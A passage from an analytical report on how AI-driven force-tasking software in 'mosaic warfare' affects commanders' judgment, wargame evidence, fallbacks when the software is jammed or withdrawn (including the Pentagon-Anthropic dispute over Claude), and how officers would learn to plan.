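War meets the feedback condition less well, since planners rarely learn whether a plan was sound. A battle manager gets better feedback than a campaign planner because he sees within minutes whether an aircraft reached its target. A person can also be an expert at one part of a job and a beginner at another without noticing the difference. A colonel may feel equally sure about transport and about whether the enemy will counter-attack, but be right only about transport.

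Software may not do better where intuition fails. Kahneman and Klein found that algorithms clearly outperform people in two kinds of setting: those with faint patterns, where consistency helps, and those so regular that the main danger is a lapse of attention. But the builders of an algorithm need the right list of variables, a reliable measure of success, many similar past cases, and conditions that stay much the same. A country fighting an enemy for the first time has few similar cases, and the enemy will try to change the conditions.

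A commander might also develop an intuition about the software, learning that it underestimates travel times at night. This too requires the software to behave consistently and the commander to get feedback. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The newer model may well be better, but a commander who has learned the old one's weaknesses will have to start again.

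### Clausewitz's glance

Soldiers had a name for a commander's intuition long before psychologists studied it. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, used the French term *coup d'œil*, meaning a glance. He described it as "the rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind misses or reaches only after long reflection. Athens, then a Marine major at an Army staff college, explained *coup d'œil* as intuitive decision making in *Unravelling the Mystery of Battlefield Coup d'oeil* and urged the services to teach officers how it works.

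*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that officers develop this ability by repeatedly exercising their own judgment, and that software takes away their chances to do so. It names three dangers: officers get used to deferring to the machine (automation bias), headquarters that share the same models will miss the same surprises, and designers build political choices into the software, where commanders can't see them. The third applies directly to machine-controlled force tasking, because somebody has to decide how the system weighs, say, a lost ship against a day's delay.

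Brittain-Hale and Soldaat report research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated advice 60 to 80% of the time, even when it was demonstrably wrong. That is roughly in line with the radiologists who followed false suggestions. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also make the larger claim that years of such deference would stop *coup d'œil* from forming, but they base it on Clausewitz, and there is little direct evidence for it.

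*Coup d'œil* is also easy to credit in hindsight, because a general who attacks on a hunch looks gifted if he wins and reckless if he loses. Kahneman and Klein point out that some people succeed by luck and then trust their own skill too much. A commander's *coup d'œil* should be tested like any other intuition, and it will pass more often for ground and movement than for the enemy's plans.

### Whether a judge of plans must be able to make them

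Critics of machine-controlled force tasking often assume that only someone who can make a plan can judge one. The strongest argument for this assumption starts with the difficulty of checking a plan. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that if software identifies a vehicle as a tank, somebody can in principle go and look. A plan can't be checked this way because the battle hasn't happened yet. Even the outcome may reveal little about the plan's quality, because the best available plan can fail and a badly reasoned one can succeed.

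A commander therefore can't judge the plan by its outcome, and a good record in past operations is only limited evidence that it will work, since the next enemy may behave differently. The commander has to work through the plan, checking who moves first, what each unit depends on, and what happens if a bridge is down. Planners do the same when they build a plan, so the argument is that an officer who has never built one won't know which parts to question.

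Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, by contrast wants the services to worry less about whether each output is correct and more about whether the whole team of people and machines notices change and adapts to it. That is sensible for a campaign that lasts months, but a commander with ten minutes to approve a strike still has to judge the plan on the screen.

People can judge things they can't make. A commander has to approve a plan before anyone has tried it, much as an engineer reviews the drawings for a bridge before it is built. The engineer may never have designed a bridge of that size, but can still find the weak joint because of training and long familiarity with bridges that fell down. This suggests that an officer could learn to judge plans by studying a great many that went wrong, without having written most of them. That is a real weakness in the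 critics' argument, though bridge reviewers have usually designed something themselves.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing one. Kahneman and Klein cite chess players who could never have found a grandmaster's move but who saw that it was right once someone led them through it. They also describe a puzzle in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer quickly, but nearly everyone accepts "sky" when they hear it. If military plans were like this, commanders could let a machine search for a plan and still recognise a good one.

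Anyone who looks can see some mistakes in a plan, such as a convoy sent 200 kilometres with fuel for only 150. Checking that no better plan exists is harder, because it means searching for one. Noticing that something is missing is harder still, because a military plan may depend on a fact that appears nowhere in it.

An easy check also helps only if people make it. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but quick addition shows that the total would then be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. A commander with a plausible plan and a deadline is under more pressure than those students.

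Explanations and simulations might make up for a commander's lack of planning experience. Software could show which unit the plan most depends on, or simulate the operation with a bridge unusable. This would help the commander find errors within the plan, but would not reveal a false assumption that the explanation or simulation shares with it.

The assumption may concern the purpose of the whole operation. Sookermany and Slensvik, who teach planning at Norway's staff college, write in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that student teams who follow the standard procedure quickly reach similar plans, which look correct. In several exercises, teams that spent longer asking what kept the enemy fighting, or how its leaders saw risk, reached very different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. Sookermany and Slensvik expect AI to reinforce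 whatever framing of the problem its designers built in. They report teachers' observations, without measurements, but they identify a fault that no explanation of a finished plan would show.

Klein's "premortem" is a simple group exercise that can help officers find what a plan is missing. A team hears that its plan has failed disastrously, and each member has two minutes to write down why. People criticise more freely when they take the failure as certain, and the exercise gives junior officers permission to voice doubts. A staff could do this with a machine's plan as easily as with its own, but the quality of the list would still depend on what the officers had seen go wrong.

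A commander needs enough experience, first-hand or learned from others, to know how plans fail, and enough knowledge of the particular units to suspect when the data about them are wrong. The commander probably doesn't need to be able to produce a plan as good as the machine's.

### Two tasks, two units and a tired crew

An invented example shows which mistakes better software would fix and which it would not. A commander wants to jam a radar and sink a patrol boat on the same night. A drone has a 0.8 probability of jamming the radar and a 0.7 probability of sinking the boat. A ship has a 0.7 probability of jamming the radar but only a 0.2 probability of sinking the boat. Each can do only one task.

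The commander has given task A a higher priority than task B. Software that fills tasks strictly in order assigns the drone to A, because it is the better unit for that task, and leaves B to the ship. If the two results are independent, the chance that both tasks succeed is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Swapping the units raises that chance to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, about three times as high.

The software in Clark and colleagues' wargames also took tasks in order of priority, so it could have made this mistake. A better program would easily avoid it. Two units can be assigned to two tasks in only two ways, while ten units can be assigned to ten tasks in more than 3.6 million. Mathematicians have long had methods for finding the best assignment without trying them all, and a computer would do this far better than a staff officer.

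The swap occurs even if the two units' results aren't independent. If bad weather affects both units, for example, the chance that both succeed changes, but it can't rise above 0.2 in the first plan or fall below 0.4 in the second.

Which plan is better depends on what the commander wants. Suppose jamming the radar would be useful even if the patrol boat escaped. Sending the drone to the radar adds 0.1 to the chance of success at A and takes 0.5 from the chance at B, so the original plan is better if A is worth more than five times as much as B. Ranking A first isn't enough to choose between the plans, because A could be worth twice as much as B or twenty times as much. A commander has to know that the software needs this ratio and have an opinion about what it should be.

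Now suppose the ship's crew has been at action stations for 30 hours, and its real chance of succeeding at task A is 0.3. The database doesn't record this. A helicopter with a 0.5 chance of succeeding at A is also available.

| Plan | Task A | Task B | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone on A, ship on B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Ship on A, drone on B, according to the data | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Helicopter on A, drone on B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
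| Ship on A, drone on B, with the exhausted crew | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

Working from the data, the best possible program picks the ship and calculates a figure of 0.49. The ship's true figure is 0.21, and the helicopter's would have been 0.35. More computing power would only make the program more likely to choose the ship. A simulation would produce the same result because it would use the same 0.7.

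A commander who knew about the crew would choose the helicopter. This takes little planning skill. A junior officer who had spoken to the ship's captain that evening could make the same choice, while a brilliant planner from another fleet might not. Planning experience helps because it teaches officers that tired crews can ruin good plans, so someone should call the captain.

The services should add a field for fatigue where they can, since each such field gives people one less thing to remember. Units in Clark and colleagues' scheme already report their condition in their bids, and a ship's crew could report hours on watch as well. But some captains will report their crews as fit when they aren't, much as the battalion in the river crossing reported less fuel than it had. And the next missing fact will be something else, perhaps a feud between two commanders who have to cooperate.

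### What the CSBA wargames tested

Clark and colleagues ran three wargames, set in 2035, partly to find out whether commanders would trust a control system's plans. In the first, US forces evacuated civilians and supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the second, they faced a regional power that was attacking American allies. In the third, which was the hardest, they had to weaken a network of radars, air defences and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya.

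Each game had two American teams with forces of roughly equal strength. The traditional team commanded a projection of today's forces and planned by hand. The mosaic team had a command cell, which set the strategy, and three planning cells, each with a third of the smaller units. The planning cells wrote task orders, and a simplified stand-in for the control system returned three courses of action to choose from. The organisers ran each turn's moves through a computer model and reported the results to the teams.

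The mosaic cells planned faster, and their planning times varied less. In the third game, only the mosaic team achieved its aims. It lost more units than the traditional team, but they cost less than a third as much to replace. Players called the control system's plans "85 percent solutions", meaning nearly complete and needing only adjustment. The figure was the players' impression, and nobody measured the plans' quality.

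Clark and colleagues concluded that commanders can come to trust such a system, since the players quickly accepted it and most of its plans. They also report that players tended to accept the units and tactics "without significant question or analysis". They attribute this to the game, in which the stand-in for the system had no real modelling behind it and described the units so simply that there was little to analyse. That explanation is plausible, but if the players had so little to analyse, the games can't show whether commanders are able to judge such plans.

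Players often doubted combinations of units they hadn't seen before and asked how these would work, but the stand-in couldn't answer. They wanted to know which units had to communicate with one another, how the whole force would move, and how much each unit contributed. This information would be useful for a real system to show. The players seem to have questioned only unfamiliar plans, which is risky if a familiar-looking plan rests on a wrong number.

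Each plan also came with a single score that combined its expected strength against the enemy with how well it fitted the task order. According to Clark and colleagues, the score was not a true measure of the force's ability, but teams relied on it to choose between the three plans. A commander who chooses a plan only because it has the highest score is not using their own judgment.

The rule against commanders building their own plans also meant that nobody could compare the machine's plan with what the same commander would have done by hand. The players did get a feel for how the system worked by changing its settings and running it again. For example, they could raise the estimate of the enemy's strength and see how the plans changed. An officer could learn to judge the software this way without being able to build a plan by hand.

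Two other features of the games limit what the results show about the concept as a whole. The enemy followed a script, which the organisers changed only when they thought an American move required it, so no human opponent was trying to exploit patterns in the software's behaviour. The mosaic team also had more people than the traditional team, which may have let it plan more actions at once, though Clark and colleagues note that a smaller team may have found it easier to agree. Because the teams differed in forces, software and size, the games can't show how much each difference contributed to the results. Clark and colleagues acknowledge these limits and ask for later games with a live enemy.

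Human experts may also have helped produce the machine's plans in these games. Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019), in *Mosaic Warfare: Small and Scalable are Beautiful*, write that the organisers used a mix of experts and planning software to imitate the control system. Paschkewitz managed the CSBA study for DARPA and was in a position to know. If experts did help with the plans, the players were partly trusting other officers' tacit knowledge, which a real control system would lack.

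The same article describes other mosaic wargames, with live opponents. In one series, teams of two to five officers fought 30 one-hour battles for a city, using prototype planning tools and many uncrewed systems. The tools often overwhelmed most of the participants, who had little experience of thinking about radio signals and jamming. Teams that couldn't exploit the new equipment fell back on conventional tactics and lost heavily in fights for buildings. The teams that got the most from it usually included a specialist in electronic warfare or communications. This finding is more convincing because Jensen and Paschkewitz favour the mosaic concept. It suggests that a commander who relies on software still needs someone at hand who knows the plan's subject.

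### When jamming cuts off the system

A commander may also have to work without a machine's plan. This takes a different skill from judging one, and it is harder in a mosaic force than in today's force. Advocates of the mosaic concept want machine control because they think people can't manage so many small units without it. If they are right, a staff that loses the software can't do the same work by hand, even slowly.

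A staff that lost the machine would have to make a cruder plan. It might put 200 units into ten fixed groups, give each group one area and one aim, and accept that many units would be in the wrong place. Officers would need to have worked out the groups beforehand, and to know roughly where everything was when the screens went blank. They would also need to accept a plan much worse than the one they lost.

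The third CSBA wargame gives a hint of how commanders might do without a machine's plan. Players who returned to the traditional team left more of the tactics to their crewed subordinate units, as mission command recommends. This narrowed the mosaic team's lead in the number of actions, although the mosaic team still acted much faster. When the traditional team began to lose units, tactics mattered more and its planning slowed. Its fifth turn took so long that it had no time for a sixth. Delegation helped until the battle went badly, which is also when an enemy is most likely to be jamming. Delegation would work less well with uncrewed units, because they have no captain to delegate to.

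Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want headquarters to keep an "analogue fallback", a way of working without the software. Officers who learned to plan by hand already have one, but those who didn't would be like Schmitt and Klein's inexperienced staff, and would need a short written procedure to follow.

### When the supplier or the government withdraws it

Software can also become unavailable for political or legal reasons, as the Pentagon found in 2026. Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its model Claude became the first to run on the military's classified networks. Claude was still the only model on those networks in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

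Anthropic's terms forbade the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to the account of the court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

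According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026), this meant that some staff went back to searching large data sets by hand in Excel, and developers lost programs they had built with Claude to sift data. Palantir would have to rebuild workflows in Maven that had been written with Claude's coding tool. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, far longer than the 180 days allowed. Some staff delayed the change, hoping the two sides would settle, and the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

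The people who returned to Excel could do so because they had recently worked that way. A staff that had used such software for ten years might have had nobody who remembered the old method. The report is based largely on anonymous users who liked Claude, and it doesn't say how much slower or worse the manual work was.

The Pentagon has since reduced its dependence on one company. Emil Michael, the official who led its side of the dispute, said he wanted several suppliers because "I need redundancy", according to Fortune (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon agreed to put the systems of seven other companies on its classified networks, as Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. Having several suppliers protects users well against losing one of them, but does nothing about jamming. It also helps less if the models make similar mistakes. And a commander who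 knows where one model tends to go wrong will have to learn where its replacement does.

The legal dispute has produced two conflicting rulings. In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless" and found them to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a parallel designation under a different law, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the exclusion stood while the request was pending (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

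### When the system is wrong

Jamming and a removal order are obvious to a commander, but there is no such warning when a system is working normally and giving wrong answers. The commander has to notice the errors before any fallback is of use.

The Iran war shows how hard it can be to check a machine's recommendations at speed. US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. That is about one every 86 seconds. If 50 officers shared the checking around the clock, they would have 72 minutes per target, and five would have about seven. Kane and Chaudhry warn that people are more likely to defer to recommendations that are fluent and give precise coordinates. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Cummings, a former adviser to Palantir, said that people using such tools in strike planning "need to verify,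 verify, verify".

One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

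Until the findings are public, nobody outside the investigation can say how much AI contributed. People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an error the CIA blamed partly on out-of-date maps and databases.

The reported causes would also call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, the strike resembles the case of the exhausted crew. The software may have worked correctly from a false record, and a person who asked how old the images were might have caught the error. If officers relied too much on the software, they needed more time or more reason to doubt it. But if somebody gave a warning and others ignored it, someone in the headquarters already had the necessary knowledge. Better planners would then have helped only if one of them had the authority to stop the strike.

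## How officers would learn to command

An officer needs about twenty years to gain the rank to stop a strike and the experience to know when to do it. The US Army almost never hires colonels from outside, so it has to develop them from people who join as lieutenants. A change in what lieutenants, captains and majors do today will affect who can command a brigade in the 2040s.

### From lieutenant to brigade commander

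The table follows the career of a hypothetical infantry officer who joins the Army at 22 and does well. The jobs come from *Infantry Branch* (2017), a U.S. Army career guide, and the dates for promotion to major and above come from Department of Defense targets. The years are approximate, and the Army may have changed some details since 2017.

| Years of service | Rank | Main schools and jobs | Planning practice |
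|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Lieutenant | Basic infantry course; rifle platoon leader for about a year; then perhaps a company's second-in-command or a battalion staff post | Plans for about 40 soldiers; may help with battalion plans |
| 4–10 | Captain | Captains' course; battalion or brigade staff; company commander for 12 to 18 months; often a spell as an instructor | Plans for a company; drafts parts of larger plans |
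| 10–16 | Major | Staff college; operations or executive officer of a battalion or brigade, normally for 24 months | Runs the planning for a whole unit |
| 16–22 | Lieutenant colonel | Battalion commander for about two years; senior staff posts | Directs and approves a staff's plans |
| 22 onwards | Colonel | War college; brigade commander for 18 to 24 months | Directs and approves larger plans |

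In a brigade's river crossing, an officer might lead a platoon over the bridge as a lieutenant. As a captain on the brigade staff, she would draft the timetable for the trucks, and as a major she would manage the dispute over which units get the road. As a colonel, she would approve the plan, knowing from experience what the captain and the major tend to get wrong. She would take part in large exercises throughout her career, and in peacetime these are her main chance to see a plan tested against an opponent.

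The Army gives some majors further training as planners at its School of Advanced Military Studies. Graduates must serve one or two years on a division or corps staff, then at least 12 months as an operations or executive officer in a battalion or brigade. The U.S. Army's *Armor Branch* (2017), the equivalent guide for tank and cavalry officers, describes an officer's years as a major as a time for "building mastery in planning and executing combined arms warfare".

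Few officers reach the end of this path. The Department of Defense aims to promote 80% of eligible captains to major, 70% of majors to lieutenant colonel and 50% of lieutenant colonels to colonel. At those rates, if 100 captains stayed in long enough, 28 would become colonels, and only some of those would command a brigade. The Army can't tell at year five which captains it will want as colonels at year 22, so it needs many more good captains than good colonels.

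### The pipeline argument

Critics of machine-controlled force tasking fear that it will damage this pipeline. Their argument has three premises:

1. Commanders' judgment comes partly from planning work.
2. Machine-controlled force tasking removes that work from junior posts.
3. Nothing else supplies the practice.

If all three are true, an army that adopts the software will start to get worse battalion commanders after about 15 years, when lieutenants who never planned by hand reach that position. Training replacements would then take about another 15 years. If any of the three is false, the armed services have much less to worry about.

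### Whether planning work builds judgment

The Army's career guidance supports the premise that staff work prepares officers for command, but more for majors than for captains. The infantry guide says there is "no substitute" for the operations and executive officer jobs in preparing majors for command. For captains, it says the same of commanding a company, and it encourages them to seek staff posts but sets no minimum time in them. The Army seems to believe that young officers learn judgment mainly by leading soldiers, and that planning becomes essential about ten years in. This is official opinion, and nobody has measured whether it is correct.

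Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz (2007), in *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance*, measured something close to judgment. They gave 143 Army officers, from lieutenants to lieutenant colonels, three tactical problems in which events departed from the plan. The officers had to identify what a commander should consider before deciding, and two raters scored how much of the critical information each officer identified.

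Among officers who had not served in Iraq or Afghanistan, scores rose steadily with rank. Officers who had served there scored higher overall, and the captains and majors among them scored about as well as the lieutenant colonels. Deployment made no measurable difference to the lieutenants' scores. Perhaps they needed some grounding before they could learn much from war, or perhaps they had been too busy with their platoons to see the wider operation.

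The results suggest that judgment improves with experience and that a deployment can substitute for several years of it. They don't show how much of the improvement came from planning, because a captain in Iraq planned, led soldiers and watched other people's plans fail in the same year. Senior officers may also have scored higher partly because the Army promotes people with good judgment.

The same report gives a reason to doubt that planning work always teaches. Shadrick and colleagues point out that beginners improve quickly with practice but may then go decades without improving further unless somebody shows them their mistakes. A captain who writes the supply section of thirty orders and never hears whether the supplies arrived could easily stop improving in this way. A major who runs a whole planning process, argues with the commander about it and then sees the plan tried in an exercise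 gets far more correction. The premise is therefore probably true, but applies much more to some planning jobs than to others.

### What the software would take away

Junior officers spend much of their time on work that teaches them little about war, such as making slides and answering headquarters' requests for data. If software took over only this work, they might plan more than they do now.

*AI Impact on the Army Officer Corps* (2026), a study by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group, estimated how much of each officer's work today's AI tools could affect. The researchers matched 131 of the Army's 177 officer specialties to civilian jobs, or surveyed officers where no civilian job was close enough. They scored each activity in a job by its importance and complexity, then calculated what share of the total score came from activities that AI could affect heavily.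 For example, if a job has three activities that score 4, 2 and 1, and AI could heavily affect only the second, the result is two-sevenths, or 29%.

The results ranged from 25% for infantry officers to 64% for family doctors, and about four-fifths of specialties scored 40% or more. Intelligence officers and logisticians, who keep many of a headquarters' running estimates, scored about 47% and 45%. These figures cover whole specialties, so they don't separate AI's effect on a lieutenant's work from its effect on a colonel's. The study also left out AI agents, which do more of a task by themselves, so the figures are probably too low now.

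The survey suggested that AI could affect more of combat officers' work in war than in peacetime. SCSP's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, a summary of the study, reports that the share for infantry officers rose from 25% in peacetime to 33% in war. Getting information and identifying objects matter far more in combat, and AI is good at both. If that is right, AI would most affect the work that officers most need to learn. But the evidence is weak, because only eight infantry officers answered the wartime questions and the researchers found them through LinkedIn.

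The effect on junior officers' practice depends on how the Army uses the time it saves. SCSP wants the Army to use it to train for war and warns against filling it with more slides. It also hopes that less paperwork would persuade more company commanders, who often work 12-hour days, to stay in the Army. The brigade at Fort Polk used the hours it saved to think about the plan.

Machine-controlled force tasking would also develop the courses of action, which the Fort Polk officers worked out themselves. An army could use AI tools to remove the paperwork and leave courses of action to its officers, but it would not be adopting the concept that Clark and colleagues proposed.

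SCSP cites a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), which found that employment had fallen 13% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. A civilian company that stops hiring beginners can try to hire experienced people from its competitors later, but the Army has no competitors to hire colonels from.

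### Other ways to get the practice

Mosaic warfare might replace some of the experience it removes, because it would put officers in command earlier. Under Clark and colleagues' scheme, a captain might control dozens of uncrewed vehicles and write the task orders for them. She would decide what matters most that night and how much she is willing to lose, and she would see the consequences by morning. Today, she might not make such decisions for a sizable force until she commands a battalion, about 17 years into her career.

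An officer who learned to command by giving tasks to the machine would get excellent practice in deciding what to ask for. She would learn less about judging its answers, because she would never have worked out for herself which vehicle could arrive in time. She would also be making these decisions before she had seen many plans fail. In peacetime, somebody would have to give her a realistic enemy to practise against.

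In the early 2000s, the Army Research Institute developed a cheaper substitute, a course called Think Like a Commander. It uses deliberate practice, which means repeating a specific part of a skill while a teacher points out errors. Students watch a film, usually two to four minutes long, of a tactical situation that is getting complicated, then list everything they would consider before acting. The instructor compares their lists with about 24 important points that experts have identified in each situation. Students get less and less time to answer as the course goes on.

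The points come under eight habits that researchers found in expert tacticians. For example, they picture the enemy as someone who is also thinking, and they have a good sense of how long things take. An officer would need much the same habits to spot a bad plan from a machine. Shadrick and Lussier reported in *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program* that captains who took the course got significantly better at picking out the critical information. After comparing such results with the scores of officers back from Iraq and Afghanistan, Shadrick and colleagues suggested that deliberate training may be "substantially more effective and efficient" than learning by experience in exercises.

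That conclusion would seriously weaken the pipeline argument if it were correct. But the course teaches students to list considerations, and the test rewards them for doing so, so students may partly have learned how to do the test. The study compared separate groups of officers, and the institute that ran it had also designed the course.

AI could also provide many more wargames. General David Berger, then head of the Marine Corps, wrote that the biggest gap in leaders' training was arguably "practice in decision-making against a thinking enemy", as Appleget, Kline and Burks report. Wargames give leaders this practice, but they need people to run them and play the enemy. *Wargaming in PME* (2021), on games in professional military education, also describes them as hard to learn and daunting for instructors who want to use them.

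A major with 24 months as an operations officer might plan for two or three large exercises. If software ran the game and played the enemy, she could play once a week for 40 weeks a year, or 80 games in total. She could also replay a game with a different plan, which no real exercise allows.

The Air Force wants software that could do this, although mainly to test ideas for future wars. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the service asked companies for systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" in a wargame. The agents could play each other, play against people or join a human team. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the service planned to use such tools for both the American side and the enemy.

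Niewood also admitted that the Air Force doesn't really know how to put the fog of war into its games, even for its own side, and hoped that AI versions of particular commanders might help. This is a serious gap for training, since commanders have to learn to handle confusion. Simulating the enemy is also difficult. China hasn't fought a major war recently that Americans could observe, so an AI Chinese general would be based on American guesses about how a real one behaves. A major who played eighty games against it might only learn to beat the simulation.

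### Whether practice in games carries over to war

The best evidence that realistic practice improves performance in war comes from air combat over North Vietnam. Between 1965 and 1968, American pilots shot down 118 enemy fighters and lost 55 aircraft in air-to-air combat, a ratio of 2.1 to one. The Air Force's ratio had been almost 14 to one toward the end of the Korean War. The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam from 1968 until 1972, and *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) describes what each service did in the meantime.

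The Air Force relied mainly on technology, including a version of its F-4 fighter with a built-in gun and, later, a centre that warned pilots where enemy aircraft were. The Navy opened a school, known as Top Gun, where crews practised against aircraft that flew like the enemy's. More than 200 naval aviators had trained there by mid-1972. When the fighting resumed, the Navy's kill ratio improved markedly, while the Air Force's stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

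The two services also flew in different formations, and the Air Force's personnel policies hurt its pilots' performance. The Navy had a better heat-seeking missile and better radar on the ships that guided its pilots. But it had introduced both by early 1967, and in the last 13 months before the bombing stopped, its pilots still shot down only nine fighters for six losses. The training therefore probably accounts for much of the Navy's later improvement.

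This is only limited reassurance for planners. Top Gun crews flew real aircraft against human opponents and knew within minutes who had won, whereas a campaign plan takes days to make and weeks to play out. The US military built its large exercises on reasoning similar to Top Gun's. According to CSBA, most losses in past wars came in people's first few fights, so the Air Force's Red Flag exercises and the Army's National Training Center are meant to give people those fights in peacetime. But much of a campaign plan concerns things that no exercise includes, such as whether an ally will open its ports.

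There is plenty of evidence on training with games and simulators, but most of it doesn't measure performance in war. *IPME 2024 Wargaming Preferences* reports consistent research findings that educational games improve knowledge and skills such as decision making. F-16 pilots let 58% fewer enemy strike aircraft through after training in a simulator, but they were also tested in the simulator. An article in War on the Rocks points out that schools have trouble measuring the effects of military education because those effects appear only when leaders use it, perhaps years later.

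The air war over Vietnam also shows how practice can teach the wrong thing. Operational tests had predicted that the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile, would hit 71% of the time. Between 1965 and 1968, American crews fired about 330 of them and got about 27 kills, a success rate under 9%. The tests had used drones that flew high and straight, and the testers had blamed any failure on poor maintenance or a badly run test. An AI wargame built in 1965 would have used the 71% figure, so an officer who played it 80 times would have learned each time to trust the Sparrow too much.

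A game also needs a way to decide who is winning, and players will learn to pursue whatever it counts. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) recounts that units inflated the numbers to please their superiors, and that only 2% of American commanders later called the count an effective measure. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, wants armies to change how they train officers before they bring AI into planning, partly so that officers don't assume such numbers show how a war is really going.

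To find out whether AI wargames build judgment that carries over beyond the game, the Army could have half the captains on a course play one every week. A year later, it could put all the captains through an exercise against human opponents, with judges who didn't know which captains had played. The exercise still wouldn't be war, but it would be a much better test than another round of the same game. No such trial has yet been made public.

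Deliberate training and games can give officers some of the practice they get from staff work, and mosaic warfare would let them command earlier in their careers. For now, the premise that only staff work supplies this practice is therefore too strong. But none of these alternatives has been shown to replace two years of running a brigade's planning.

### What the services and schools are doing

In 2025 and 2026, the US armed services worked mostly on giving officers AI tools or training specialists to build them. They did much less to address how future commanders will learn to plan.

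In December 2025 the Army announced 49B, a new officer specialty in AI and machine learning. Officers transfer into it from other branches, take graduate-level training and learn to build and run the Army's AI systems. They then owe three years of service, according to Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* (2025), which also reports a new robotics career field for warrant officers, who are technical specialists. The first 49B officers were due to change specialty by the end of September 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*. In April 2026 the Air Force approved its own plan to recruit, train and keep AI experts, according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Building Up AI Workforce* (2026).

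These specialists could help a commander a lot, because someone in the headquarters could explain why the software sent the tanker north. But they won't help an infantry captain learn to plan, and becoming a specialist may be a risky career move. An article for the Modern War Institute reports that the Army declined to promote three officers from its AI scholars programme barely three years after they finished graduate school. The Army had spent more than $350,000 on each of them. The numbers are small, but the scholars did worse in promotion than officers in general.

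RAND, a research institute, argued in August 2026 that the Air Force should treat AI as a readiness issue in all its critical career fields rather than leave it to technical specialists. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, reports that RAND recommends "stackable" certificates for officers and warrant officers. An officer would take a short course when a job called for it, and the courses would add up over a career. Just before joining a unit that uses a matching tool, for example, a battle manager might learn how the tool ranks its answers.

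Courses given just before officers need them would suit people who can't leave their jobs for a year, and are less likely to be out of date. They could help officers judge the software, but wouldn't teach the planning skills officers also need to judge the plan, unless the Air Force added certificates in planning.

The schools face a more immediate problem, because their students already have the tools. Richards and Arrington note that the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its department-wide AI platform, in August 2026. Students may also arrive with less practice at thinking for themselves. In *AI and Critical Thinking*, Hoffman (2026) warns that undergraduates who rely on AI could become officers with "flabby thinking". Hoffman admits that the research is not conclusive, and also expects AI to help staffs by questioning assumptions that nobody in the room would challenge.

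Instructors use AI too. Stenson's *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force* describes an AI-written test question on Army doctrine that relied on an outdated manual. The person preparing the test noticed the error only because they were an expert on the subject. If the next generation of instructors learns doctrine from such tests, fewer of them will notice these errors.

CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education* proposes that Army schools collect students' plans, decisions and critiques of one another's work, and use them to train the Army's AI models. This would give the Army a practical reason to keep students planning without AI. If students used AI for their assignments, the Army would be training its models on other models' output and would learn very little about how officers think.

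### Ways to protect expertise

Several writers have proposed ways to preserve officers' expertise. The table shows how each would work, what resources it would require and how much evidence supports it.

| Safeguard | How it protects expertise | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence line | Leaders decide which tasks soldiers must be able to do unaided, then train and test them | Training time, and agreement on the list | None yet |
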